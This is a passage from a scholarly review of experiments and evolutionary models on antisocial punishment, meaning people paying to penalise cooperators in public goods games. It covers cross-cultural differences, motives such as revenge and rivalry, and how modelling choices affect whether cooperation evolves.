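A city's average punishment of cooperators could be high because many people punish them a little or because a few punish them heavily. In *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) reanalysed the 2008 data to find out which. Each participant had made 30 punishment decisions, one for each of three other players in each of ten rounds. Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes a population contains a few types of people, then estimates how each type behaves and which type each person most probably belongs to.

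Two types of participant described the data well. About 65% of participants punished free riders and spent less on punishing someone the more that person gave. The other 35% also punished free riders, but they spent more on punishing someone the further that person's contribution rose above their own. Because both types punished free riders, changing the mix of types changes antisocial punishment a lot and the punishment of free riders only a little, which matches the pattern across the 16 cities.

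Antisocial punishers made up between 44% and 59% of participants in the Arabic-speaking and the Orthodox or formerly communist samples, and between 18% and 22% in the English-speaking, Protestant European and Confucian ones. In Athens and Istanbul, which Bruhin and colleagues group together as Southern Europe, only 24% of participants were antisocial punishers, but spending on antisocial punishment was the second highest of the six regions. A fairly small number of people there seem to have punished cooperators heavily.

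The mix of types in a group also predicted its members' earnings. Members earned an average of 25.5 tokens a round in groups with no antisocial punishers and 15 in groups with four. Four free riders who did not punish one another would have earned 20 each. The prediction is partly circular, though, because Bruhin and colleagues identified the types from the same penalties that reduced the earnings.

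The types may not be lasting traits. Bruhin and colleagues classified people separately for the first and last five rounds, and concluded that the types were mostly stable because 76% of people stayed in the same one. But about 62% would have done so by chance, since most people belonged to the larger type in both halves. Of the 314 people the model classed as antisocial punishers in the first half, only 153 stayed in that class in the second. The others may have been reacting to what was happening in their group.

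### Games with a single round

Antisocial punishment can occur even in one-round games, where it cannot be revenge for an earlier penalty in the game. *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2008) compared Swiss and Russian participants in such a game. Antisocial punishment was negligible among the Swiss but occurred among the Russians, who also cooperated less. *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2007) also found it in one-round games that covered both urban and rural Russia.

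*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) later reported different results from 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic.) The students played one round without punishment and then, in new groups, one round with it. They also stated how much they expected others to contribute and, in the second round, how much punishment they expected to receive.

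| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Britain | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Morocco | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Turkey | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Punishment raised contributions significantly only in the United States and Britain, although students there punished free riders about as much as students in Morocco and Turkey did. Antisocial punishment was low everywhere but, contrary to Weber and colleagues' prediction, slightly higher in the United States and Britain.

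The students differed more in what they expected. Americans and Britons expected higher contributions from others and more punishment for free riding, though they overestimated the punishment. Americans and Britons who expected more punishment also tended to contribute more, while in Morocco and Turkey expected punishment was unrelated to contributions. The threat of punishment can therefore work better in one country than in another even if people in both are equally willing to punish.

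Willingness to cooperate was fairly similar too. Conditional cooperators were the largest group in all four countries, although students in Morocco and Turkey matched others' contributions less closely. These students were willing to add about 0.29 tokens for each extra token others gave on average, compared with 0.44 in the United States and Britain. Weber and colleagues conclude that beliefs about others' contributions explain most of the difference in cooperation. This explanation fits Morocco better than Turkey, at least in the game without punishment. In that game, Turkish students expected about as much from others as American and British students did but still contributed less.

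Weber and colleagues cite experiments in Italy by Maria Bigoni and others that also suggest beliefs matter. People in the north and south were similarly willing to cooperate if others did, but northerners expected more cooperation from others.

The results for Turkey are hard to reconcile with those of 2008, when students in Istanbul punished cooperators much more than students in Nottingham did. The later study included both cities. The most obvious change is that the later game had only one round with punishment, which left no time for feuds. Punishment was also weaker, since each token spent removed two from the target instead of three. Neither change explains why antisocial punishment appeared in one-round games in Russia. An experiment that varied only the number of rounds in all of these countries could show how much of the difference between societies depends on what players have already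 done to one another.

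## Why do people punish cooperators?

A free rider who pays to harm a high contributor is harming someone who has just made them richer. The motive could be revenge or rivalry, or the player may simply have made a mistake. These explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the rules.

### Revenge

High contributors do most of the punishing of free riders, so a free rider who wants revenge has good reason to target them. Players in the 16-city experiment didn't know who had punished them, but Herrmann and colleagues found that people who received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. This held across all the cities together, even after allowing for how much the punisher and the target had contributed. The relationship was strong in seven individual cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven.

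The same pattern could appear if everyone in a failing group became more hostile, so a more informative test is to let people retaliate against the person who punished them.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis 2004), a first draft of a study published in 2008, describes such a game. Groups of four played ten rounds with a punishment stage much like the one in Zurich. In a third stage, players saw how many points each of the others had assigned to them and could buy points against those people in return. Only players who had been punished could do this, because others might have saved their ordinary punishment for the end, when the target could no longer retaliate. Players received new identifying numbers every round, so they couldn't carry a grudge against a particular person into the next one.

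In the sessions where groups changed every round, the 36 participants punished one another 136 times, and the targets retaliated a quarter of the time. More than half of those who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they received, and 13% returned more.

| Average contribution in the last round, changing groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets could strike back (36 people) | 1.8 | 3.1 |
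| Targets could not strike back (12 people) | 2.8 | 9.3 |

Most punishers were not punished in return, but the risk of revenge made people less willing to punish free riders. The second row comes from a single session, so its exact figures mean little. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports the same reluctance among cooperators and finds that groups earned less than they did without punishment.

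How much counter-punishment harms cooperation seems to depend on what players can find out about each other. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto and colleagues kept groups together and gave each player a fixed number, so players could follow each other's behaviour from round to round. They compared their results with earlier ones from games without counter-punishment and found no sign that it lowered cooperation. Contributions depended much more on whether players could communicate.

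Bystanders also sometimes approve of revenge. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) ran a public goods game with several punishment stages and asked how bystanders judged the punishment. Players began to retaliate in the later stages, and bystanders favoured retaliation too when the original punishment had been harsh. In *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis varied who did the punishing to make bad motives easier or harder to suspect, and conclude that this suspicion drives people to strike back. Since people can rarely tell why they were punished, even a punisher who only wants to enforce fair contributions may provoke revenge.

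But revenge can't be the whole explanation. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, point out that in the 16-city data people punished cooperators in the very first round, before they had anything to avenge. People also punished cooperators in one-round games in Russia. Everyone in these games decides at the same time, so some players may have punished because they expected to be punished themselves, but that is closer to self-defence than to revenge.

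### Is revenge tuned to deterrence?

*Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, a 2017 article on the psychology of deterrence, explains revenge with the idea that a desire to punish can evolve because it deters others. In the model in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, individuals who make a sacrifice to retaliate can benefit overall when others can find out, at some sacrifice to themselves, who has recently retaliated. In *Revenge*, a review of the research, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) also argue that vengeance has an evolutionary logic, although it looks purely destructive. They want researchers to study acts of revenge within the cultures where they occur, because such acts can also change those cultures over time.

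People often take revenge where the offender is unlikely to learn from it, which suggests that revenge isn't finely tuned to deterrence. According to *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* (2020), revenge outside the laboratory is about as severe as the offence, but usually comes after a delay and in a different area of life. Someone who finds their car tyres flat a month after insulting a colleague may never connect the two. Revenge may still deter friends who know the story from insulting that colleague.

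In Nikiforakis's changing groups, avengers couldn't protect themselves, since nobody could recognise them in the next round. Their revenge deterred people mainly from punishing free riders. Revenge therefore had its own free-rider problem in this game, because the avenger paid for it while every free rider gained from the punishers' caution. The avenger would keep much more of the benefit in a small community where people recognise one another, so these experiments are only weak evidence against deterrence as the origin of revenge.

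### Rivalry

A player may also punish a cooperator to get further ahead. In the four-player game, someone who pays 1 token to remove 3 from another player gains 2 on the target but falls 1 behind relative to each of the two bystanders. If a free rider has 44 tokens, the three contributors have 24 each, and the free rider spends 4 tokens punishing one of them, the free rider's lead over that contributor grows from 20 tokens to 28, while the lead over each of the other two shrinks from 20 to 16.

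| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider's earnings | 44 | 40 |
| Target's earnings | 24 | 12 |
| Earnings of each other contributor | 24 | 24 |
| Free rider's lead over the target | 20 | 28 |
| Free rider's lead over each other contributor | 20 | 16 |
| Free rider's lead over the average of the three | 20 | 20 |

A player who wants to beat the others on average therefore gains nothing by punishing. Rivalry can explain antisocial punishment in this game only if people compare themselves with one person at a time. Envy doesn't explain it, because the free rider is already ahead of the cooperator. The free rider would have to want to widen that lead, or to protect it against the punishment that is probably coming.

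Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, tested rivalry as a motive by varying how punishment affected the difference in earnings between punisher and punished. They had 213 students in Zurich play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of three. Each player chose whether to cooperate or defect and stated, for every combination of choices the other two might make, how much they would spend on punishing them.

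In one version, each token spent on punishment took 3⅓ tokens from a cooperator or 2½ from a defector. There was only one bystander, so a token spent on punishing a cooperator lowered the average of the other two players by about 1.7. The punisher therefore gained relative to that average as well as relative to the target. In the other version, each token spent took only one from the target, so the punisher gained nothing relative to the target and fell further behind the bystander.

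| Share who punished | Each token removes 2½ or 3⅓ | Each token removes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

When punishment could no longer widen the gap, the defectors almost completely stopped punishing. Falk and colleagues conclude that these players punished out of spite, wanting to increase the difference between their own earnings and the target's. Revenge could not have been the motive, because there was only one round. Defectors might have wanted to retaliate in advance against cooperators, but cooperators punished in both versions, so this motive would not explain why defectors punished so much less in one of them.

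Another possible explanation is that defectors had only a mild wish to do harm and found it too expensive in the one-for-one version, where harming a cooperator cost more than three times as much per token destroyed. An experiment can't easily rule this out, because the change in the gap equals the damage minus the price. But the cooperators' behavior counts against it. When harming defectors became more expensive, the cooperators who punished still took about 8 tokens from a defector, and spent roughly 2.5 times as much to do it. If price alone explains the results, the defectors' motive must have been far weaker than the cooperators'.

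The 34% figure may also be too high. When Falk and colleagues had another 102 students respond to choices that other players had actually made, four of the 23 defectors (17.4%) punished cooperators. The sample is small, so the true share is uncertain.

The defectors also punished other defectors about as often as they punished cooperators, even though harming cooperators cost less. Both count as antisocial punishment, but if so many defectors will punish anyone, much of this punishment may have little to do with the target's generosity.

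### Looking bad beside a cooperator

Players can also compete over reputation. A person who gives 10 tokens looks generous if the others in the group give 5, but stingy if they give 20. If someone is about to choose a partner from the group, the person who gives 10 has a reason to want the others to give less.

Pleasant and Barclay (2018) suggest that people who contribute little punish more generous people to stop them from making low contributors look bad. They tested this in a public goods game with punishment. Antisocial punishment was more common among participants who knew they would afterwards compete to be chosen as a partner in another game than among those who had no such game ahead. Taking someone's tokens doesn't make that person look less generous, though, so the tactic works only if the target then contributes less.

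People may dislike a very generous person even when nobody is choosing partners. In experiments by Parks and Stone (2010), participants wanted to expel group members who gave a lot to a common pool and took little from it. Some objected that such a person set a standard the others didn't want to meet, and others saw the person as breaking the group's rules. Someone can want a person expelled without being willing to pay to harm them, so these experiments show that the dislike exists but not that it is strong enough to produce costly punishment.

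If defectors resented generosity, we would expect them to single out cooperators for punishment, but the defectors in Falk and colleagues' experiment did not. However, the game was anonymous and lasted only one round, so nobody lost anything by looking mean. Resentment of generous people probably matters more where others are watching and can choose whom to work with, as they usually can outside the laboratory.

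### Group identity

Bryson and colleagues regard all costly punishment as a form of aggression, and say that some people in any population are inclined to it. They argue that people hold back this aggression when cooperation is likely to be worthwhile, and especially when they see the cooperator as part of their own group. A large contribution from an outsider may look more like an attempt to dominate. If students in different cities make different assumptions about strangers, this could explain why antisocial punishment varies so much between cities.

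To explain why people punish at all, Bryson and colleagues also propose that punishing can bring status. People who see someone act aggressively may be more careful about confronting that person later. But in the 16-city experiment nobody found out who had punished whom, so punishers could not gain status from it. As with revenge, the behaviour would have to be a habit carried over from settings where others can see it.

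The evidence for this theory is indirect. It comes from simulations and from further analysis of the 16-city data, in which all players were anonymous and the experimenters did not vary group membership. The obvious experiment would be to tell players that some members of their group came from their own town and others did not, and then see whether they punished generous outsiders more than generous neighbours.

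### Mistakes

Some people may punish a cooperator because they have misunderstood the game. Experimenters try to prevent this by testing participants on the rules. Falk and colleagues, for example, did not begin until every participant had answered every question correctly. But these tests don't prevent participants from punishing by accident or trying it out of boredom.

The one-for-one version of Falk and colleagues' game gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. Mistakes were just as easy to make in that version, yet none of the 46 defectors punished a cooperator and only one punished a defector. An error rate of 2% or 3% could have gone unnoticed in a group that small. Errors may therefore account for some of the five cooperators, out of 73, who punished other cooperators when punishment was cheap, but they can't account for the 16 defectors, out of 47, who punished cooperators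 under the same conditions.

### Can punishing cooperators help the group?

Bryson and colleagues found that the lowest contributor in a group sometimes punished the second-lowest, apparently to make that person give more while the punisher kept free riding. If this worked, the other two members would benefit too, so one person would pay for a gain to the whole group, much as in prosocial punishment.

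*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that punishing cooperators can help sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish unconditional cooperators, who cooperate whatever others do.

Punishing an unconditional cooperator could give a free rider a stronger reason to cooperate. Suppose that in the four-player game, a free rider has driven two conditional cooperators to stop contributing, while the fourth player still gives 20 tokens every round. The project then pays everyone 8 tokens, and the free rider earns 28. With full cooperation the free rider would earn 32, only 4 tokens more per round. If the others punished the fourth player until that player stopped giving, the free rider would earn only 20, and a return to full cooperation would be worth 12 tokens a round.

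A conditional cooperator who is contributing nothing when they punish someone who contributes 20 would look just like a spiteful free rider in the data. Some of what researchers count as antisocial punishment could therefore be an attempt to restore cooperation.

This would be a roundabout strategy, though. Punishing the free rider directly costs the same per point and doesn't require a generous person to stop giving first. The strategy also depends on knowing that the target gives unconditionally, which takes several rounds to find out. And in the 16-city data, groups with more antisocial punishers earned much less. Punishing cooperators may help a group under particular conditions, but there is no sign in those data that it usually does.

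### Which of these motives also lie behind the punishment of free riders?

In Falk and colleagues' game, about 60% of cooperators punished defectors even when punishment could not change the gap in earnings, so these cooperators can't have been trying to catch up. The researchers think the cooperators wanted to retaliate against people who had behaved unfairly. The share was about nine percentage points higher when punishment did narrow the gap, so rivalry may have added a little, but most cooperators who punished seem not to have needed that motive.

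Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated retaliation from the wish to deter. In each game, two people could entrust money to a third, the trustee. The money then grew, and the trustee returned half of it, a quarter or nothing. One of the two investors could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings. In some games the trustee received a message about the punishment. In others the trustee wasn't told and couldn't work it out from the final payment.

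The 111 men who could punish spent more to punish a trustee who had returned nothing than one who had returned a fair share, even when the punishment was secret. They spent even more when the trustee would find out, so they also cared about deterrence. In some games a computer decided how much the trustee returned. The punishers lost just as much in those games but had nobody to blame, and they punished less, so they were reacting to how the trustee had treated them, not only to the difference in earnings.

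In the primate experiments described earlier, chimpanzees reacted to theft and capuchin monkeys to having less, so the two reactions can occur separately, at least in these captive animals. The chimpanzees resemble Crockett and colleagues' participants, who punished more when someone had chosen to wrong them. Some people react to having less, as the capuchins did. In studies cited by Watson and colleagues, people paid to harm high earners more often when the gap was large, or when it might have come from luck or cheating. Neither species closely matches the defectors in Zurich, who harmed partners who had less than they did.

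People are not good at reporting their own wish to retaliate. Crockett and colleagues asked participants to rate their motives on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.1 for deterrence but only 1.8 for retribution. Only the deterrence ratings matched how people had behaved. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) studied motives less directly, by putting people into teams of three that had to agree on each decision and reading the members' messages to one another. Emotion was the main reason both for the initial punishment and for striking back.

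The desire to harm someone who has wronged you seems to drive much of the punishment of free riders, as well as revenge against the people who punish them. Cooperators resent the free riding, and free riders resent the penalty. It would be difficult to remove this motive from only one side. Rivalry is easier to separate, because in Zurich it seems to have driven most of the punishment by defectors and very little of the punishment by cooperators. If that holds more generally, one-for-one punishment in a repeated game should end rivalrous punishment but not feuds, because people who want revenge would still pay for it.

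## What happens in evolutionary models when anyone can be punished?

Experiments can show that people punish cooperators, and sometimes why, but not how this habit could survive selection. For a long time, most evolutionary models couldn't show this either, because their designers let only cooperators punish. When later researchers let defectors punish too, punishment often stopped helping cooperation.

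### How staying out lets punishers take hold

Punishers struggle to become established among free riders. Sigmund thought the most promising solution was to let people decline to join the game. He had helped build the best-known model of this kind, published in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007).

In a population of 100, five random members at a time receive an offer to play a public goods game. Loners decline and take a fixed payoff of 1 unit. Defectors join and contribute nothing. Cooperators contribute 1 unit. Punishers also contribute 1 unit, and then pay 0.3 for each defector in the group to fine that defector 1. The contributions triple, and everyone who joined gets an equal share. If only one player joins, there is no game and that player receives 1, like a loner.

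Suppose that S players join, of whom K contribute (punishers included), P punish and D defect.

| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Loner | 1 |
| Cooperator | 3K/S − 1 |
| Defector | 3K/S − P |
| Punisher | 3K/S − 1 − 0.3D |

Each player earns 2 if all five join and contribute, and 0 if all five join and defect. Joining therefore beats staying out only when enough of the others contribute. Players sometimes copy one another, preferring those who earn more, and very rarely switch to a random type.

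Without punishers, the population cycles. Defectors spread among cooperators because they earn more. Once nearly everyone defects, players earn nothing from the game, so loners spread. Once nearly everyone is a loner, the few who still play are in very small groups. Contributors get back 3/S of each unit they contribute, where S is the group size. That is 0.6 in a group of five but 1.5 in a pair, so contributing becomes profitable and cooperators spread again.

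Punishers, like cooperators, can enter a population of loners. There are no defectors there to punish, so punishers earn as much as cooperators. Once punishers are common, a defector who joins four of them earns 2.4 − 4 = −1.6, while each punisher earns 1.1. Only cooperators, who are second-order free riders here, can replace the punishers, and only by chance. A single cooperator takes over a population of 100 punishers with probability 0.01. At the other steps of the cycle, a single newcomer takes over with probability between 0.07 and 0.25, so punishers stay common much longer than any other type.

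| Share of time spent with each type | Defectors | Loners | Cooperators | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary game without punishers | 13% | 48% | 39% | – |
| Voluntary game with punishers | 5% | 9% | 14% | 72% |
| The same, but punishers also fine loners | 8% | 28% | 24% | 40% |
| Compulsory game with punishers | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |

In the compulsory game, nobody can opt out, so loners never replace the defectors. The first punisher therefore loses 1.2 units of payoff by punishing four defectors, and soon dies out. When punishers can also punish loners, the problem is similar but milder, because the first punishers appear among loners and lose payoff by punishing them.

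In the main version of this model, only defectors could be fined. Hauert and colleagues also let punishers fine cooperators who failed to punish, but this made little difference because punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely present together. Defectors and loners could not punish anyone in any version.

### Twenty-four strategies

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction. In their model, a strategy combines a move in the game (cooperate, defect or stay out) with three separate yes-or-no decisions on whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners. These decisions give eight possible punishment rules for each move, or 24 strategies in total. Hauert's punishers, who cooperate and punish only defectors, use one of the 24. Like most of this literature, Rand and Nowak count only the punishment of cooperators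 as antisocial.

A player's payoff is

π = g − βa − γb

where g is what the player earns from the public goods game or from staying out, a is the number of others in the group who punish the player's move, and b is the number of others whom the player punishes. Each penalty takes β from its target and costs the punisher γ.

At each step, one random member of the population changes strategy. With a small probability it picks a strategy at random. Otherwise it copies another member, chosen with probability proportional to e^π, where π is that member's payoff. A player who earns 1 unit more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

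When random changes are very rare, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The population then nearly always contains a single strategy, and its history depends on how easily one strategy can replace another. The probability that a single A-player takes over a population of 100 B-players is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ e^(π_B(i) − π_A(i)))

where π_A(i) and π_B(i) are the average payoffs when i players use A, the product runs from i = 1 to k and the sum from k = 1 to 99. If the two strategies always earn the same, every product equals 1 and ρ is 1/100, as with the cooperators who replace punishers by chance. Rand and Nowak calculated ρ for every pair of strategies, and from these values the share of time that the population spends with each strategy. They repeated this for 100,000 random combinations of the return on contributions, the loner's payoff, and the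 cost and severity of punishment.

| Average share of time | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can punish | 33.7% | 18.4% | 47.9% |
| Only cooperators can punish, and only defectors | 86.8% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| All 24 strategies | 33.6% | 29.6% | 36.8% |

With the usual restriction, punishment raised cooperation from 34% to 87%. With all 24 strategies, cooperation fell back to 34%, and it stayed below half in more than 98% of the combinations. Punishment remained common. Strategies that punish cooperators accounted for roughly 40% of the time, as did those that punish defectors and those that punish loners (some strategies punish more than one type). Punishment therefore lowered the population's payoffs without increasing cooperation.

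### Why loners who punish cooperators resist invasion

Each move in the cycle has one natural enemy, and the most successful strategies punish that enemy.

| Population of | Threatened by | Most common strategy with that move | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors | Punish only defectors | 21.3% |
| Defectors | Loners | Punish only loners | 20.0% |
| Loners | Cooperators | Punish only cooperators | 21.8% |

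In Hauert's example, two cooperators are in a group with three loners. If the loners don't punish, the cooperators earn 2 each and the loners 1 each, so cooperation spreads. If the loners punish the cooperators, each cooperator loses 3 and ends with −1, while each loner loses 0.6 by punishing and ends with 0.4. The loners are worse off than before, but they now earn more than the cooperators. Since players copy whoever earns more, punishment defends the loners by stopping cooperation from spreading.

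In Rand and Nowak's formulas, the defence starts even earlier. A single cooperator among 99 loners never finds a partner, so it contributes nothing and receives the loner's payoff of 1. The loners still punish it, which subtracts 4 and leaves it with −3. Punishing lowers the loners' average payoff only to 0.99, because each seldom meets the cooperator. Each loner is then about 54 times as likely as the cooperator to be copied. If loners could punish only contributions, the first cooperator would earn as much as they do, and punishment would begin only once two cooperators met.

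It is odd that loners punish someone who wanted to cooperate but found no partner. Hauert and colleagues describe staying out as collecting mushrooms instead of joining a collective hunt. A mushroom gatherer might well resent successful hunters, but has less reason to attack someone who had nobody to hunt with.

Rand and Nowak call this punishment self-interested because it protects a strategy against competitors. It is not quite in the individual's interest, though, because a loner who leaves the punishing to others gets the same protection and keeps the whole payoff of 1. Loners therefore also face the second-order free-rider problem. Loners who don't punish can by chance replace those who do, after which cooperators can invade and the cycle continues.

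### Do people who opt out punish cooperators?

Loner strategies account for about four-fifths of the time the population spends with strategies that punish cooperators. But most experiments use compulsory games, which have no loners. Rand and Nowak suggest that many people who look like free riders in these games would prefer to stay out, and that these people do much of the antisocial punishing. They tested this in 2010 with people recruited online.

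In both experiments, groups of four played one round, and each player had 40 cents. Contributions doubled, so full cooperation would have paid 80 cents each. Players could instead opt out and take 50 cents. They then played a compulsory version with new partners before learning how the first game ended.

In the first experiment, 32% of the 73 people who had the choice opted out. As predicted, those who opted out contributed less than the others in the compulsory game, about 20 cents on average compared with 31 cents, but this was still half of what they had.

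The second experiment had 196 participants, of whom 25% opted out, and the compulsory game included punishment. Players could pay 4 cents to remove 12 from another player, or 8 cents to remove 24. They stated in advance what they would do to someone at each level of contribution. People who had opted out would spend an average of about 2.4 cents punishing someone who gave at least as much as they did, twice as much as the other participants would. They did not punish low contributors significantly more than the others did. The difference in punishing people who gave at least as much shrank somewhat and became less certain when Rand and Nowak controlled for the punishers' own contributions.

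Two later experiments with a more varied group of participants did not reproduce this result. In these experiments, free riders did most of the punishing of cooperators, and loners did hardly any. This is a problem for Rand and Nowak's model. The compulsory version lets defectors do the punishing, but in it selection never favours cooperation over defection. That version could explain why free riders punish cooperators, but not why so many people cooperate.

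Still, the basic observation behind the model is well supported. Rand and Nowak reanalysed the first round of the 16-city experiment and found that in five of the cities, people were not significantly more likely to punish someone who gave less than they did, compared with someone who gave as much or more.

### Lattices, groups and frequent exploration

Antisocial punishment also changes the outcome outside voluntary games. In a 2010 model by Rand and three co-authors, players occupied the points of a lattice and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, report that antisocial punishment in this model kept cooperators from invading a population of defectors, at least when low payoffs affect who dies and not who reproduces.

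Many researchers had expected dividing a population into groups to favour prosocial punishment, for reasons like those behind the group-selection argument. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, tested this by varying group size and how often individuals moved between groups. Under a range of these conditions, antisocial punishers could prevent both prosocial punishment and cooperation from evolving.

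Hauser and colleagues studied populations in which players often try strategies at random. Earlier work had suggested that this exploration helps cooperation by steadily supplying punishers. In the compulsory game with Hauert's numbers, if cooperators, punishers and defectors are equally common, a defector meets 1.33 punishers on average and loses 1.33 units. Contributors lose a net 0.4 units by contributing and an average of 0.2 more by punishing, so they do better than defectors.

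But random exploration also produces players who punish cooperators. When all eight strategies of the compulsory game are equally common, half of the players punish cooperators and half punish defectors. Everyone loses about 2 units to penalties, so contributors again earn 0.4 units less than defectors, as they would without punishment. In simulations with less frequent exploration, punishment also failed to make selection favour cooperation, in both compulsory and voluntary games.

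This argument depends on random players punishing cooperators as often as they punish free riders. Real people who experiment may be more likely to try punishing free riders, especially in a place like Boston. If so, the two kinds of punishment would not cancel out.

Defectors can also retaliate against particular punishers. In a 2008 model by Janssen and Bushman, cited by Hauser and colleagues, such retaliation made punishment much less effective at promoting cooperation. Wolff (2012) found that the mixture of types seen in experiments could survive selection when both punishment and counter-punishment are costly. Free riders who retaliate can do well if punishers then leave them alone and conditional cooperators tolerate some free riding.

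### Assumptions that bring cooperation back

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, kept antisocial punishment in the voluntary game but let only players who joined the game punish or be punished. Defectors could still punish cooperators, but selection favoured cooperation again when random changes were rare. Because loners could no longer punish, cooperators could always invade a population of them.

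It is more reasonable to assume that loners can't punish cooperators if they live far away than if they gather mushrooms near the same village. Hauser and colleagues also found that the remedy fails when exploration is frequent. Players who join the game then lose payoff both by punishing and by being punished, while loners avoid both losses, so punishment makes joining less attractive.

In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) left out loners and put players on a large lattice, where each played with its nearest neighbours and sometimes copied one of them. The four types were cooperators who don't punish, defectors who don't punish, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. When contributions were multiplied by 3.8, cooperators survived in clusters even without punishment,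 and antisocial punishers almost always died out.

When contributions were multiplied by only 3, cooperators needed punishment to survive. If the lattice held only punishing cooperators and punishing defectors, the cooperators always died out, however little punishers lost by punishing and however much their targets lost. But when defectors who don't punish were also present, punishing cooperators could take over completely.

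On a lattice, punishing cooperators can spread even when defectors punish too, because antisocial punishers also have second-order free riders, the defectors who don't punish. At the edge of a cluster of punishing cooperators, both kinds of defector suffer the same fines, but the antisocial punisher also gives up some of its payoff to punish, so the non-punishing defector does better and replaces it. A thin layer of non-punishing defectors forms around the cluster and keeps the antisocial punishers away, while the cooperators inside can beat the defectors in the layer. In one simulation with 640,000 players, punishing cooperators nearly vanished at first, but a single small cluster survived and eventually filled the lattice.

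Punishing must therefore reduce the punisher's own payoff enough to handicap antisocial punishers, but not so much that cooperators can't sustain it. The population must be large, since in a small one the last cluster would probably die out by chance. Players must also have stable neighbours. When Szolnoki and Perc let everyone mix freely, defectors won whenever contributions were multiplied by less than the group size.

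In a third approach, players pay into an institution that punishes others, instead of punishing them directly. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, let players support an institution that fines defectors, one that fines cooperators, both or neither. When players couldn't see which institutions existed, adding the institution that fines cooperators reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points. The drop was much smaller than in Rand and Nowak's model, but loners in García and Traulsen's model could not punish.

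If players could see the institutions and adjust their behaviour, antisocial institutions no longer threatened cooperation. The population settled into a mixture of supporters, who pay for the prosocial institution, and opportunists, who cooperate only when it exists. One supporter is enough to create it. With a return of r on each contributed unit, a supporter who pays γ always earns r − 1 − γ. An opportunist earns r − 1, but only if at least one of the other n − 1 players is a supporter. If x is the share of opportunists, this happens with probability 1 − xⁿ⁻¹, and the two types earn the same when

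x = (γ / (r − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

With r = 3, γ = 0.7 and groups of five, opportunists make up 77% of the population, but 73% of groups still have an institution. In groups of 20, supporters would make up only about 5% of the population, but around two-thirds of groups would still have an institution. Opportunists are second-order free riders, but they do no lasting damage because they stop cooperating when no supporter is present, which makes being a supporter worthwhile. Someone who pays for an antisocial institution in this population earns at most 0.8, while the others earn 1.3.

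The result relies on one person being able to fund an institution that fines every defector. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, objects to a similar feature of earlier models, in which the same contribution buys more punishment when there are more defectors. In his model, the money in a punishment fund limits how much harm the fund can do. Cooperators can pay into a prosocial fund and defectors into an antisocial one. Each fund is multiplied, then part of it is spent on punishing the other side and the rest on punishing people on the same side who did not contribute.

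With groups of nine and a fund divided equally between these two uses, the outcome depended on both returns.

| Return on the public good | Return on the punishment fund | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 9 | Low | Defectors who don't punish |
| Above about 9 | Low | Cooperators who don't punish |
| Low | High | Defectors who punish cooperators |
| High enough, though it can be below 9 | High | Cooperators who punish defectors |

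When the return is above 9 in a group of nine, contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so punishment is useful to cooperators mainly below that level. Neither side's punishers evolved unless the fund spent enough on punishing its own second-order free riders. This differs from Hauert and colleagues' finding that such punishment hardly matters, probably because Salahshour started with all the types equally common. A fund can then punish second-order free riders from the beginning, whereas in Hauert's model these free riders rarely met punishers and defectors at the same time. We therefore learn more from Salahshour's results about which kind of punishment wins from an equal start than about how punishment spreads when it is rare.

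Reputation can also favour prosocial punishment, as in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012). All these remedies make punishing cooperators less profitable or restrict who can do it, but none removes the ability entirely.

### Does selection for cooperation bring antisocial punishment with it?

In Rand and Nowak's model, cooperation and the punishment of cooperators do not evolve together in the same individuals. Four of the 24 strategies combine them, and each had an average frequency of 0.0%.

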